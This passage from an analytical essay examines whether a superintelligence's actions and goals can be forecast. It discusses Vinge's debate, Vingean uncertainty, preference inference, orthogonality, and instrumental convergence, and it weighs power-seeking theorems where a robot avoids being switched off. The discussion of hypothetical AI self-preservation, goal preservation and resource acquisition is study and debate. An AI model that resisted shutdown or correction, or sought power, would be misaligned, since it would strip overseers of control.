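Nielsen's claims were better supported when they concerned things that no mind could do. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They proved it using facts familiar since the 1920s, which suggests that people may find further limits in theories they already have. Nielsen also mentioned a problem from computer science called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to work out what a huge circuit does from a short description of it. On an ordinary computer the work grows exponentially with the length of the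 description, and he said that quantum computers could not solve the problem efficiently either. A superhuman machine could solve small cases but not modestly larger ones.

Vinge conceded the point. He remembered claiming, or having a character in a story claim, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure. Nielsen had given clear examples of goals that would stay out of reach. If our physics is right, one such example is enough to refute the claim that what follows the Singularity is "completely unknowable".

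Nielsen knew that these limits could not show much about how anyone would live. He was not sure that people could forecast social, political or economic institutions after the Singularity, since they do it badly even now. He also questioned whether superhuman machines would try to dominate us. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both have a claim to be the Earth's dominant species because they mostly occupy different niches. Vinge liked this comparison. He suggested that the new minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, although "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in our part of the universe. Both men were guessing about what such minds would want, which they could not work out from the laws of physics.

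### Bostrom on steering

Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, because it means that we cannot get knowledge of the world after the Singularity, not only that we lack it. If we believed this, he argued, we would have no reason to try to bring the Singularity about in a desirable way.

To see why, compare two present policies, A and B. Let f stand for a possible future, P(f | A) for its probability if we choose A, and V(f) for how good it would be. The expected advantage of A over B is the sum, over all futures, of

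[P(f | A) − P(f | B)] × V(f)

If nothing we do now changes our estimates of what comes later, every bracket is zero and the two policies are equally good. But even a small difference is enough to justify a choice. If a good outcome has a 51% chance under A and a 50% chance under B, we should choose A unless its drawbacks outweigh that gain. So people can have good reason to try to influence the future even when they can predict very little about it.

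The claim of unpredictability may still be true, since true beliefs can have unwelcome consequences, but Vinge could not hold it in full because he wanted to influence the outcome. In 1993 he wrote that people were free to establish the initial conditions of the Singularity, though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may be unclear. In his 1998 replies he said that if the takeoff was soft, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhuman minds might be like. Such speculation can save lives only if people can learn something about those minds from it.

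Vinge's point about merging minds raises a difficulty that Bostrom's argument does not address. If our notions of good and evil don't fit the new world, we may be unable to determine V(f), and then we would not know what to do even if we knew the probabilities perfectly.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion to Kelly in 1995 that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations become too weird for anyone to interact with. In 1998 Vinge thought self-destruction would be a better explanation.

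### Whether the claim stops people thinking

Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He said this stopped all further inquiry, much as religious believers do when they appeal to the will of God. Hanson, making a similar complaint, wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyze that world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

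The charge fitted the young Yudkowsky. In November 1996, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) advertised an essay that explained "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity". By 1998 he had a more useful reason to distrust such discussion. He wrote in his comment for Hanson that when people imagine an unfamiliar world, they fill the gaps with what they are used to, most of which comes from human evolution and human society. He proposed that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity should be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no such assumptions. This is a good test for a forecast, but it is not a reason to give up forecasting. Yudkowsky himself went on to predict that human bodies and human civilisation would not survive.

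Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds despite his intuition, and he attached a 1996 essay as proof. In the essay he calls the post-human world "beyond human knowing" in one sense, then describes it at some length. Its minds combine and divide as the work requires, and the losers in a competition go on taking part. Vinge's belief in a limit to what could be known did not stop him from thinking about what lay beyond it, but he was a novelist and could treat a guess as a story. Hanson worried about readers who took the word "unknowable" literally.

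### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge now defended only his milder claim, that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", which he still thought very credible. Hanson (1998) found this claim hard to object to. He told the list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson also granted that future technology might allow styles of thinking radically different from ours. They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would admit that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

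Vinge even described a kind of superhuman mind that people might understand fairly well. Most human thought is unconscious, and the self-aware part of the mind may be small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than ours but base its decisions on an enormous amount of unconscious work, much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Although he no longer thought he could argue for the strong claim, he wrote in the same replies that his intuition still favoured it. In 2008 he told Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" than most people, and he brought up the goldfish again.

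He also kept the word "singularity", although some people on the list preferred "horizon". Michael Lorrey argued that people can see further ahead as they become more intelligent, so the limit recedes and they never reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the change this way. But he doubted that the person who arrived would be the same one who set out, as "horizon" suggests. A human child develops from a four-cell embryo and in some sense includes it, yet he found it odd to describe this as an embryo passing a horizon. He had compared a person's essence, in speaking to Kelly, to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water quite blue, and some of the blue is still visible if the bath is emptied into a swimming pool. In the end, the change is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic, where the dye could no longer be seen.

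If Vinge is right, some mind may eventually understand the world after the Singularity, but it is very unlikely to be one of us. Lorrey's view is more optimistic, but it does not help us forecast either, because the people who will see further do not exist yet.

### Abilities, actions, experience and final goals

Participants in the 1998 debate treated knowing a superhuman mind as one thing, but it involves at least four questions: what the mind can do, what it will do next, what it is like to be that mind, and what it ultimately wants. Someone might know the answer to one and not the others.

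Nielsen's limits apply to the abilities of any mind, so the strong claim that nothing beyond the Singularity can be known is false. But we can't infer from them how close a particular mind will come to those limits. A superintelligence that couldn't travel faster than light could still do almost everything people have hoped or feared it would.

Finney's argument applies to actions as long as they are described in general terms. The butterfly is right to flee from the woman, though it could never predict her path across the meadow. Similarly, we can be confident that a shopkeeper will open his shop tomorrow without knowing what he will say to his first customer.

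We may well be unable to know what it is like to be a much more capable mind, as Bostrom accepted. Even if we knew that the future would be full of minds enjoying the greatest possible pleasure, we might be unable to imagine that pleasure, and in this sense, he wrote, they could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson's abstract language does not help, because one can describe a feeling correctly without knowing how it feels. Vinge said in the 1997 interview that he had tried, for his stories, to imagine emotions that superhumans have and humans lack. This ignorance matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because we can predict behavior without sharing the experience behind it, just as a person blind from birth can learn that drivers stop at red lights.

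We learn little about final goals from any of the four objections. The laws of physics limit what an agent can get, but it can still want something impossible. The butterfly is right to flee whether the woman collects for a museum, for money or to please her son, and escaping doesn't reveal her reason. Bostrom's argument about steering shows why we would like to know a superintelligence's goals, but not that we can discover them.

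Hanson's objection helps most, because it suggests that we could at least understand such a goal if somebody told us what it was. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. That goal is very easy to understand, but countless others are just as easy to state, and a general knowledge of minds does not tell us which of them a particular mind will have. We would have this problem even if Vinge were wrong about the goldfish and we could fully understand superhuman minds. To solve it, we need other evidence, such as the values of the people who build the mind, which Bostrom proposed to use, or the pressures of selection, which Hanson preferred.

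## Why knowing an agent's skill does not reveal its wants

Finney's butterfly showed that a creature can make correct predictions about people without understanding them. Ten years after that debate, Yudkowsky asked how anyone can predict a smarter opponent. In *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, two posts from October 2008, he considered a weak chess player facing a strong one. The weak player can't guess the strong player's next move, but he can be nearly certain that he will lose. This forecast depends on knowing that the strong player wants to win, which is so obvious in chess that it is easy to overlook.

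### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge ran into this difficulty as a young writer, when he tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but the character's ideas will be no better than the author's. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others later explained these ideas, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection.

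According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves to build a program that played better than they did. The principle does not apply to noughts and crosses, where a child can learn perfect play and no opponent can do better. It also assumes that the person predicting has no computer, since he could otherwise run a copy of the program.

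But the better the programmers made Deep Blue, the surer they could be that it would win. *Vingean uncertainty* is this combination of less confidence about an agent's actions and more confidence about their result. The Elo rating system puts a number on the second part:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is one player's lead in rating points, and E is his expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. If D is 400, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games he should score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula has no term for the position on the board, so it cannot predict his next move. Another player with the same rating but a different style would have the same expected score.

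Such forecasts can be extremely confident. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the writer says he would bet his life savings that the chess program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single one. Ignoring draws, he would have a 95% chance of winning that bet if AlphaZero were about 1,300 Elo points stronger than the grandmasters. He also thinks the world's cleverest people can't understand AlphaZero's best moves.

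Yudkowsky also asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would predict that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His belief that Kasparov was better changed only his forecast of the final position, which he thought was more likely to be a win if Kasparov was playing.

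Two players can look identical to someone predicting their next move and still have different chances of winning. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for each program's next move are the same, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

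Suppose that in each position you give a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has seen something you missed. If your estimate is accurate, Deep Blue will make such a move about once in 20 turns, and it will usually be brilliant. RandomBlue will make one just as often, but at random, and most will be as bad as they look. Over 40 moves, the chance that RandomBlue makes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. You should therefore expect to do worse after a surprising move by Deep Blue, but better after one by RandomBlue.

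Unpredictable behaviour is not in itself a sign of intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, but that you can be fairly sure of beating him.

### The goal behind the forecast

In Yudkowsky's other example, a local friend drives a passenger to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns, and he need not even know where in the city they started. He can still predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. The first of these is about what the friend wants, and the other two are about skill. If the friend wanted to take him to a restaurant instead, the same skill would get them there.

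Some readers thought Yudkowsky was making too much of this. One observed that a thermostat set to 20°C has the same property. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is a good objection to treating the situation as mysterious, but it also clarifies the role of the goal. We predict 20°C from the dial setting, and someone who knew only that the thermostat worked perfectly could not say how warm the room would be.

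A forecaster who is unsure of an agent's goal has to average over the possibilities:

P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome | goal, skill)

where the sum runs over all the goals the agent might have. Learning that the agent is highly skilled changes the last term and leaves P(goal) as it was. Imagine a chess player who is 400 points stronger than his opponent but may have taken a bribe to lose. If he is trying to win, his expected score is 0.91, and if he is trying to lose it is close to zero, because losing is easy. With even odds on the bribe, the forecast is about 0.45. If he were 800 points stronger, it would rise only to about 0.5, and we would know no better who was going to win.

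The bribe hardly matters for a player 400 points *weaker* than his opponent. He can expect to score 0.09 if he tries to win and nothing if he doesn't, so we can predict his defeat without knowing which he wants, because his opponent's skill largely decides the game. The more capable an agent is compared with everything that stands in its way, the more the outcome depends on what it wants. If we did not know a superintelligence's goal, we could predict only that it would probably get something it wanted, though agents with quite different final goals may share some instrumental ones.

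### Whether behaviour gives the want away

Arbital suggests that if we can compactly describe the past results of an agent's actions, we may guess that this kind of result is its goal. Someone who had never heard of chess could watch a thousand of Kasparov's games and notice that, however differently they went, they usually ended with the other player's king trapped or the other player giving up. He could reasonably conclude that Kasparov was trying to achieve this, but only by assuming that Kasparov was good at getting what he wanted.

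Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner p, which includes all her rationality and all her biases, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy π:

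p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. Even with this knowledge, the observer cannot determine from the policy alone both the agent's reward function and its planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

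Take a woman who always orders tea when a café offers tea and coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | Picks the option she wants most | Tea |
| Tea 0, coffee 1 | Picks the option she wants least | Tea |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Orders tea whatever she wants | Tea |

More observations do not help. If the café adds water and she chooses it over coffee but not over tea, the second explanation still fits if she wants coffee most and tea least. We could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and a woman who always acted against her wants might misreport them too.

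Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, though most people would do so and call the second and third explanations silly. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose such a program describes a woman who wants R and plans according to p. Adding two minus signs turns it into a description of a woman who wants the exact opposite and is systematically wrong about how to get it. The two programs are almost the same length, so we cannot work out which woman we are watching by favoring short programs.

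The silly explanations may even be the shortest. A realistic account of a person has to include her complicated biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation that a person always wants to do exactly what she does requires only a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that the realistic account is more complex, and call this a conjecture, whereas the argument about minus signs is a proof, provided that the programming language can express basic operations such as negation briefly.

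All three explanations predict the same order, but which one is true matters to anyone who wants to help her. If the second is true, a friend who brings her tea every morning is doing exactly the wrong thing. It also matters if she becomes better at choosing. She would keep ordering tea if that was what she wanted, but she would switch if she had wanted coffee all along. An observer who knew everything about her past behaviour could not tell which would happen. A forecaster has the same problem when he watches a fairly capable mind and tries to predict what it will do once it is much more capable.

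### Assumptions about people and about other minds

People still work out one another's wants every day, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. Some are about which wants are likely, and others are about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

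Researchers often make one such assumption, that people are "noisily rational", choosing each option with probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value to them. If the woman now orders tea nine times out of ten, the assumption implies that tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than coffee. She can't prefer coffee, because the assumption makes the option she values more the more likely choice. But it also treats mistakes as random, and people make some mistakes repeatedly. If a man always puts off his tax return and pays a fine, a researcher using this method may conclude that he prefers paying the fine to filing on time.

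Assumptions about rationality carry over fairly well to a much more capable mind, because a mind that always got the opposite of what it wanted would not count as highly capable. A superintelligence might also have fewer of the biases that make people hard to read, so in that respect its wants could be easier to infer than ours.

Knowing an agent's skill does not remove all the ambiguity about its wants. Even perfectly rational behaviour is consistent with a mind that wants exactly what it does, and with one that wants nothing, since neither could make a mistake. Final goals are also hard to separate from instrumental ones. Even if a woman is perfectly rational, her savings do not show what she is saving for. Armstrong and Mindermann say that if an agent is known to act optimally, observers can settle such ambiguities by watching it in every sort of environment, with every possible connection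 between actions and results. For a superintelligence, this would include environments in which nobody could stop it, which nobody could safely set up as a test.

Assumptions about likely wants carry over much less well to minds with a different origin. When a woman walks through the rain to a bakery, her behaviour fits a desire for wet shoes as well as a desire for bread. We conclude that she wants bread because we have met many people who like bread and none who like wet shoes. We learned what people usually want by being human and living among others, and we have no similar knowledge of a mind that is not human.

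These judgements vary even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in an experiment was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. People even assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Judgements that differ this much about humans are a poor guide to something nobody has met before. Its skill alone would not supply the missing information, though knowing how its makers built it, or testing its preferences, might supply some of it.

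### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that we could not "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's actions even if we knew its final goal. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

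This is Vinge's Principle as a proof by contradiction. It shows only that there is at least one decision a person cannot predict, not whether he would fail once in a million decisions or nearly every time. Most people can correctly predict that a superintelligence, asked for the product of seven and eight, will answer 56 if it wants to give the right answer. A beginner can likewise predict Kasparov's move when only one is legal, and neither prediction makes the predictor any more intelligent.

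The proof also leaves out how the prediction is made. Someone could predict what the machine will do by running a copy of it, much as a clerk could work through a chess program by hand. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the person and the copy together are at least as intelligent as the machine, but then the result applies only to unaided people. In practice, the copy might be too slow or too dangerous to run.

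Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction of superintelligent behaviour can do better than chance, and says we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He also mentions theorems from computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But programmers can often determine this for a particular program. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on systems whose large-scale behaviour can be predictable even though nobody can predict their details without running them step by step.

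He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. This is doubtful, because a novice who thinks all 20 legal moves are equally likely will be no more surprised by a world champion's choice than by a club player's. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. As Yampolskiy notes, such an agent need not be cleverer than we are. An AI might surprise people by searching for solutions where they seldom look, even if it is less competent than they are.

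Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI is impossible. This does not follow from the proof, since we can sometimes rule out a harmful action without predicting which harmless one an agent will choose. Yudkowsky gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do in the game, but he knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

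It is much harder to be sure which actions are possible for a superintelligence acting in the wider world. It might know facts that we don't and use them in ways we would not recognise as a plan even if we saw them. Yampolskiy quotes a historical argument that people of the tenth century could not have anticipated what people of the twentieth could do, though both had much the same brains. This argument is a better reason for pessimism about safety than the proof, though it is less certain.

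None of this bears on what a superintelligence would want. Yampolskiy's result is meant to hold "even if we know terminal goals of the system", and he accepts that such goals can be completely arbitrary.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a more capable agent, or rewrites its own program, has to decide whether to trust the result before it knows what the result will do. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent, often one very similar to oneself, without being able to predict its exact actions. MIRI researchers studied the problem to learn how an AI could improve itself safely.

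An agent has to judge its successor's design in general terms, because simulating the successor in every situation and checking each action would require doing all the successor's thinking itself. According to Arbital, the agent may refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there exists". In chess, for example, it might establish that for every move the successor makes, the successor will have calculated that no other legal move offers a better chance of winning, but it cannot establish that the successor will move its knight to f3 on move twelve.

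Deep Blue's programmers knew how the program searched through possible continuations and scored the resulting positions, so they had good, if informal, reason to believe that it was trying to win and would choose its moves well. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff as saying that we may be able to predict what a smarter agent will bring about "by inspecting its design".

This reasoning is hard to make fully rigorous. Suppose an agent wants a proof that its successor, which reasons by the same rules, will never prove anything false. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove even its own consistency, so the agent cannot get this proof. If the successor reasons by stronger rules, the agent has to trust even more. The agent could accept less than a proof, but then a small chance of error with each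 successor could add up over a long line of them. Arbital describes work on formalising such reasoning as slow and only just begun.

The agent in this problem at least knows what it is checking for, because it wants the successor to share its goal. People who build a superintelligence would also have to approve it without knowing what it will do, and they would need to find its goal in the design. Deep Blue's programmers could find its goal there because they had written the rules it used to score positions.

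## What can be forecast without knowing the final goal

People who cannot identify a superintelligence's final goal from its design or behaviour can still ask what it would need for almost any goal. Most strangers, for example, have some use for money, whether they want to pay for an operation or buy a boat. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) based this kind of forecast on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a mind's abilities do not reveal what it wants. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still share many instrumental goals.

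### Any intelligence with almost any goal

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A mind can use that skill for any end, just as someone who can find the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route to a casino.

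Bostrom allowed a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are logically possible, so it does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they had chosen. Bostrom thought a machine with a simple goal, such as computing the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human values.

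Bostrom argues that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily reject counting sand as a pointless goal. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and might book all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine might lack the ability to grasp them and still be very good at getting what it wants.

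Bostrom also finds support in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still not come to care about people. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right, because it would also hold if a mind could have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.

These replies defend the thesis by limiting what it claims. If intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, it is hardly surprising that it does not determine which goals a mind has. It is less clear whether the machines people can actually build would combine great skill with bizarre goals, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains an objection on this point. Evolved creatures developed perception, learning and reasoning to meet their needs, so what they learn depends on what they need to survive and flourish.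 On this view intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and stories about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values.

This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could become intelligent without valuing anything. A learner needs some standard for what deserves its attention. But winning at chess or predicting the next word of a text can serve as that standard, so the values need not be the ones evolution selects for. Bostrom expected intelligent aliens to care about food, injury and their young because they would have evolved. He thought an artificial mind could be stranger than an alien because it need not have evolved. The objection is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible minds, but it is a reason not to treat a real machine's goals as a random pick from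 all the possible ones.

### From a final goal to an instrumental one

A forecaster can predict a step without knowing an agent's goal if the step is about equally likely under every goal the agent might have. For example, if the agent would try to secure a supply of electricity with 90% probability under each possible goal, the overall probability is 90%, however likely each goal is. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some steps are likely under almost any goal.

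Bostrom credited the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to survive, keep their present desires, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. His example was filling in a tax return, which most people have good reason to do but no drive to do.

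Survival is the simplest case. A machine that wants to compute digits of pi will compute more of them if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own life. This reasoning holds only if the goal extends into the future and the machine can serve it better by surviving. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the obvious exception of an agent whose only goal is to kill itself. Another exception is a program that could leave its work to an exact copy. Bostrom thought that for such software, preserving the goal might matter more than keeping any particular machine running.

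Yudkowsky and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why an agent would want to keep its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Gallow describes an agent for which this reasoning fails. It wants to press the left-hand button of two as often as possible, but each press of that button makes it want to press only the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand one changes its goal back. The agent therefore can't act on its goal without changing it. Bostrom adds more ordinary exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. People also choose to have children while expecting that this will change what they value.

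In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper for *Philosophical Studies*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that even in the ordinary case, an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail in instrumental rationality. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values, as humans roughly do, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't. The reply works well for Gandhi, who would be choosing the pill while he still cared about the future victims. It has less force for an agent whose goals drift without its ever choosing to change them.

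Better thinking and more information help with most goals because they help an agent predict and plan. I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises *expected utility*, the average of how much it values each possible result, weighted by probability. Such an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. But information is seldom free, and some goals require ignorance, such as being surprised by a novel's ending. Thinking can also become less useful to an agent over time, as with Bostrom's example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

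The argument for expecting an agent to seek resources, whatever its goal, is that matter and energy can be put to almost any use with good enough technology. This can apply even to goals that sound easy to satisfy. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them in a minute, then keep using resources to check that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but with no other goal, the machine would lose nothing by continuing. Gallow's counterexample is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing better technology would just delay the delivery. Resources may also not be worth pursuing for an agent with poor technology, or for one whose rivals already hold everything within reach.

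### A theorem about keeping options open

Examples like these do not show how common the exceptions are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for most goals. The proof applies to an agent that moves between a finite number of states, gets a fixed reward in each, and tries to collect as much reward as it can.

Imagine a robot at a junction. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can enter a red, a blue or a green room and stay there forever. Nobody knows what the robot wants, so suppose that its value for each of the four end states is an independent random draw from one continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to get the highest value. Being off is therefore the best result in a quarter of the draws, and going right is better in the other three quarters. With n rooms instead of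 three, the robot goes right with probability

n/(n + 1)

which is 99% for 99 rooms.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it can get what it values from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off is worth ½ to the robot on average. The best of the three rooms is worth ¾ on average, so going right gives the robot more power.

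The theorem does not depend on random draws. Suppose we know that the robot values the four end states at 10, 4, 2 and 1, but not which value belongs to which state. There are 24 ways to assign them. Six of these give the 10 to being off, and the other 18 make it better to go right. Turner and colleagues count goals this way and show that, whatever the starting values, at least as many rearrangements favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the other choice. This requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as it does here, because any of the three rooms could swap places with being off.

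The agent also has to care about the distant future. If the robot cared only about the next state, the number of rooms further on would make no difference, and the robot would be equally likely to go either way. It must also be able to find the best room. A robot that picked a room at random would get ½ on average, the same as it would get from being off. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about lotteries. Some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

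Turner and colleagues proved their results only for agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but say the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Even an optimal agent will sometimes pass up power as they define it. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a village with two inns, or to a crossroads from which she can reach either those inns a little later or a third inn elsewhere. The crossroads gives her more power, ¾ against ⅔ by the earlier measure. But she should go there only if the third inn is the best of the three, which has a probability of one third. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures and call this kind of choice a detour.

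### What is useful to have and what is rational to seek

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. He argues that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who replies that a superintelligence could get money and technology with few drawbacks is already assuming something about what it wants.

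Gallow then tested the claim about pursuit. He represented an agent's desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out, spread probabilities over all such desires, and asked what the agent would choose. He counted an act as convergent if the agent would choose it with a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. Even by this low standard, he found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list. He did find biases towards keeping one's desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

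The bias against chance has a simple explanation in some cases. Suppose an agent can have tea, have coffee, or toss a coin to decide between them. The expected value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of tea and coffee, so it can never be better than both. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's taste in drinks can therefore predict that it won't need the coin, though this forecast is not very useful.

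In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original claim. He describes each position an agent might be in by its *lotteries*, the sets of odds over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If the robot at the junction could still switch itself off after going right, with no penalty, going right would be strictly better in three quarters of the draws and equally good in the rest. A robot that breaks ties by tossing a coin would then go right seven times out of eight.

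Some increases in power would appeal to every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. For example, suppose an agent can raise the probability of any one of three possible outcomes to at most 40%, or to 60% with more money. Whatever its preferences, it could use the money to move some probability from the outcome it likes least to the one it likes most. Tarsney also shows that such an agent would accept a small risk of a bad result to gain this kind of power.

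Tarsney thinks his results give some support to the claim about survival, because a living agent could usually bring about the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow's suicidal agent is an exception, because an agent that cares whether it exists does not regard being idle as the same outcome as being dead. Their results are compatible because Tarsney uses a simplified choice in which the agent gives up nothing it wants by staying alive, and Gallow does not.

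Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then Tarsney's comparison often gives no answer. Merely counting options does not help. Suppose an agent could accept one lottery, with a ½ chance of tea, ⅓ of coffee and ⅙ of water. Or it could go to a counter that offers two lotteries:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept at once | ½ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| Counter, lottery A | ⅓ | ½ | ⅙ |
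| Counter, lottery B | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |

The counter offers more choice, but it is better only if the agent prefers coffee to tea, and an agent with random tastes is equally likely to prefer either. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and serve as a convergent goal. Forecasters who know nothing about the final goal often won't be able to tell which option an agent will choose.

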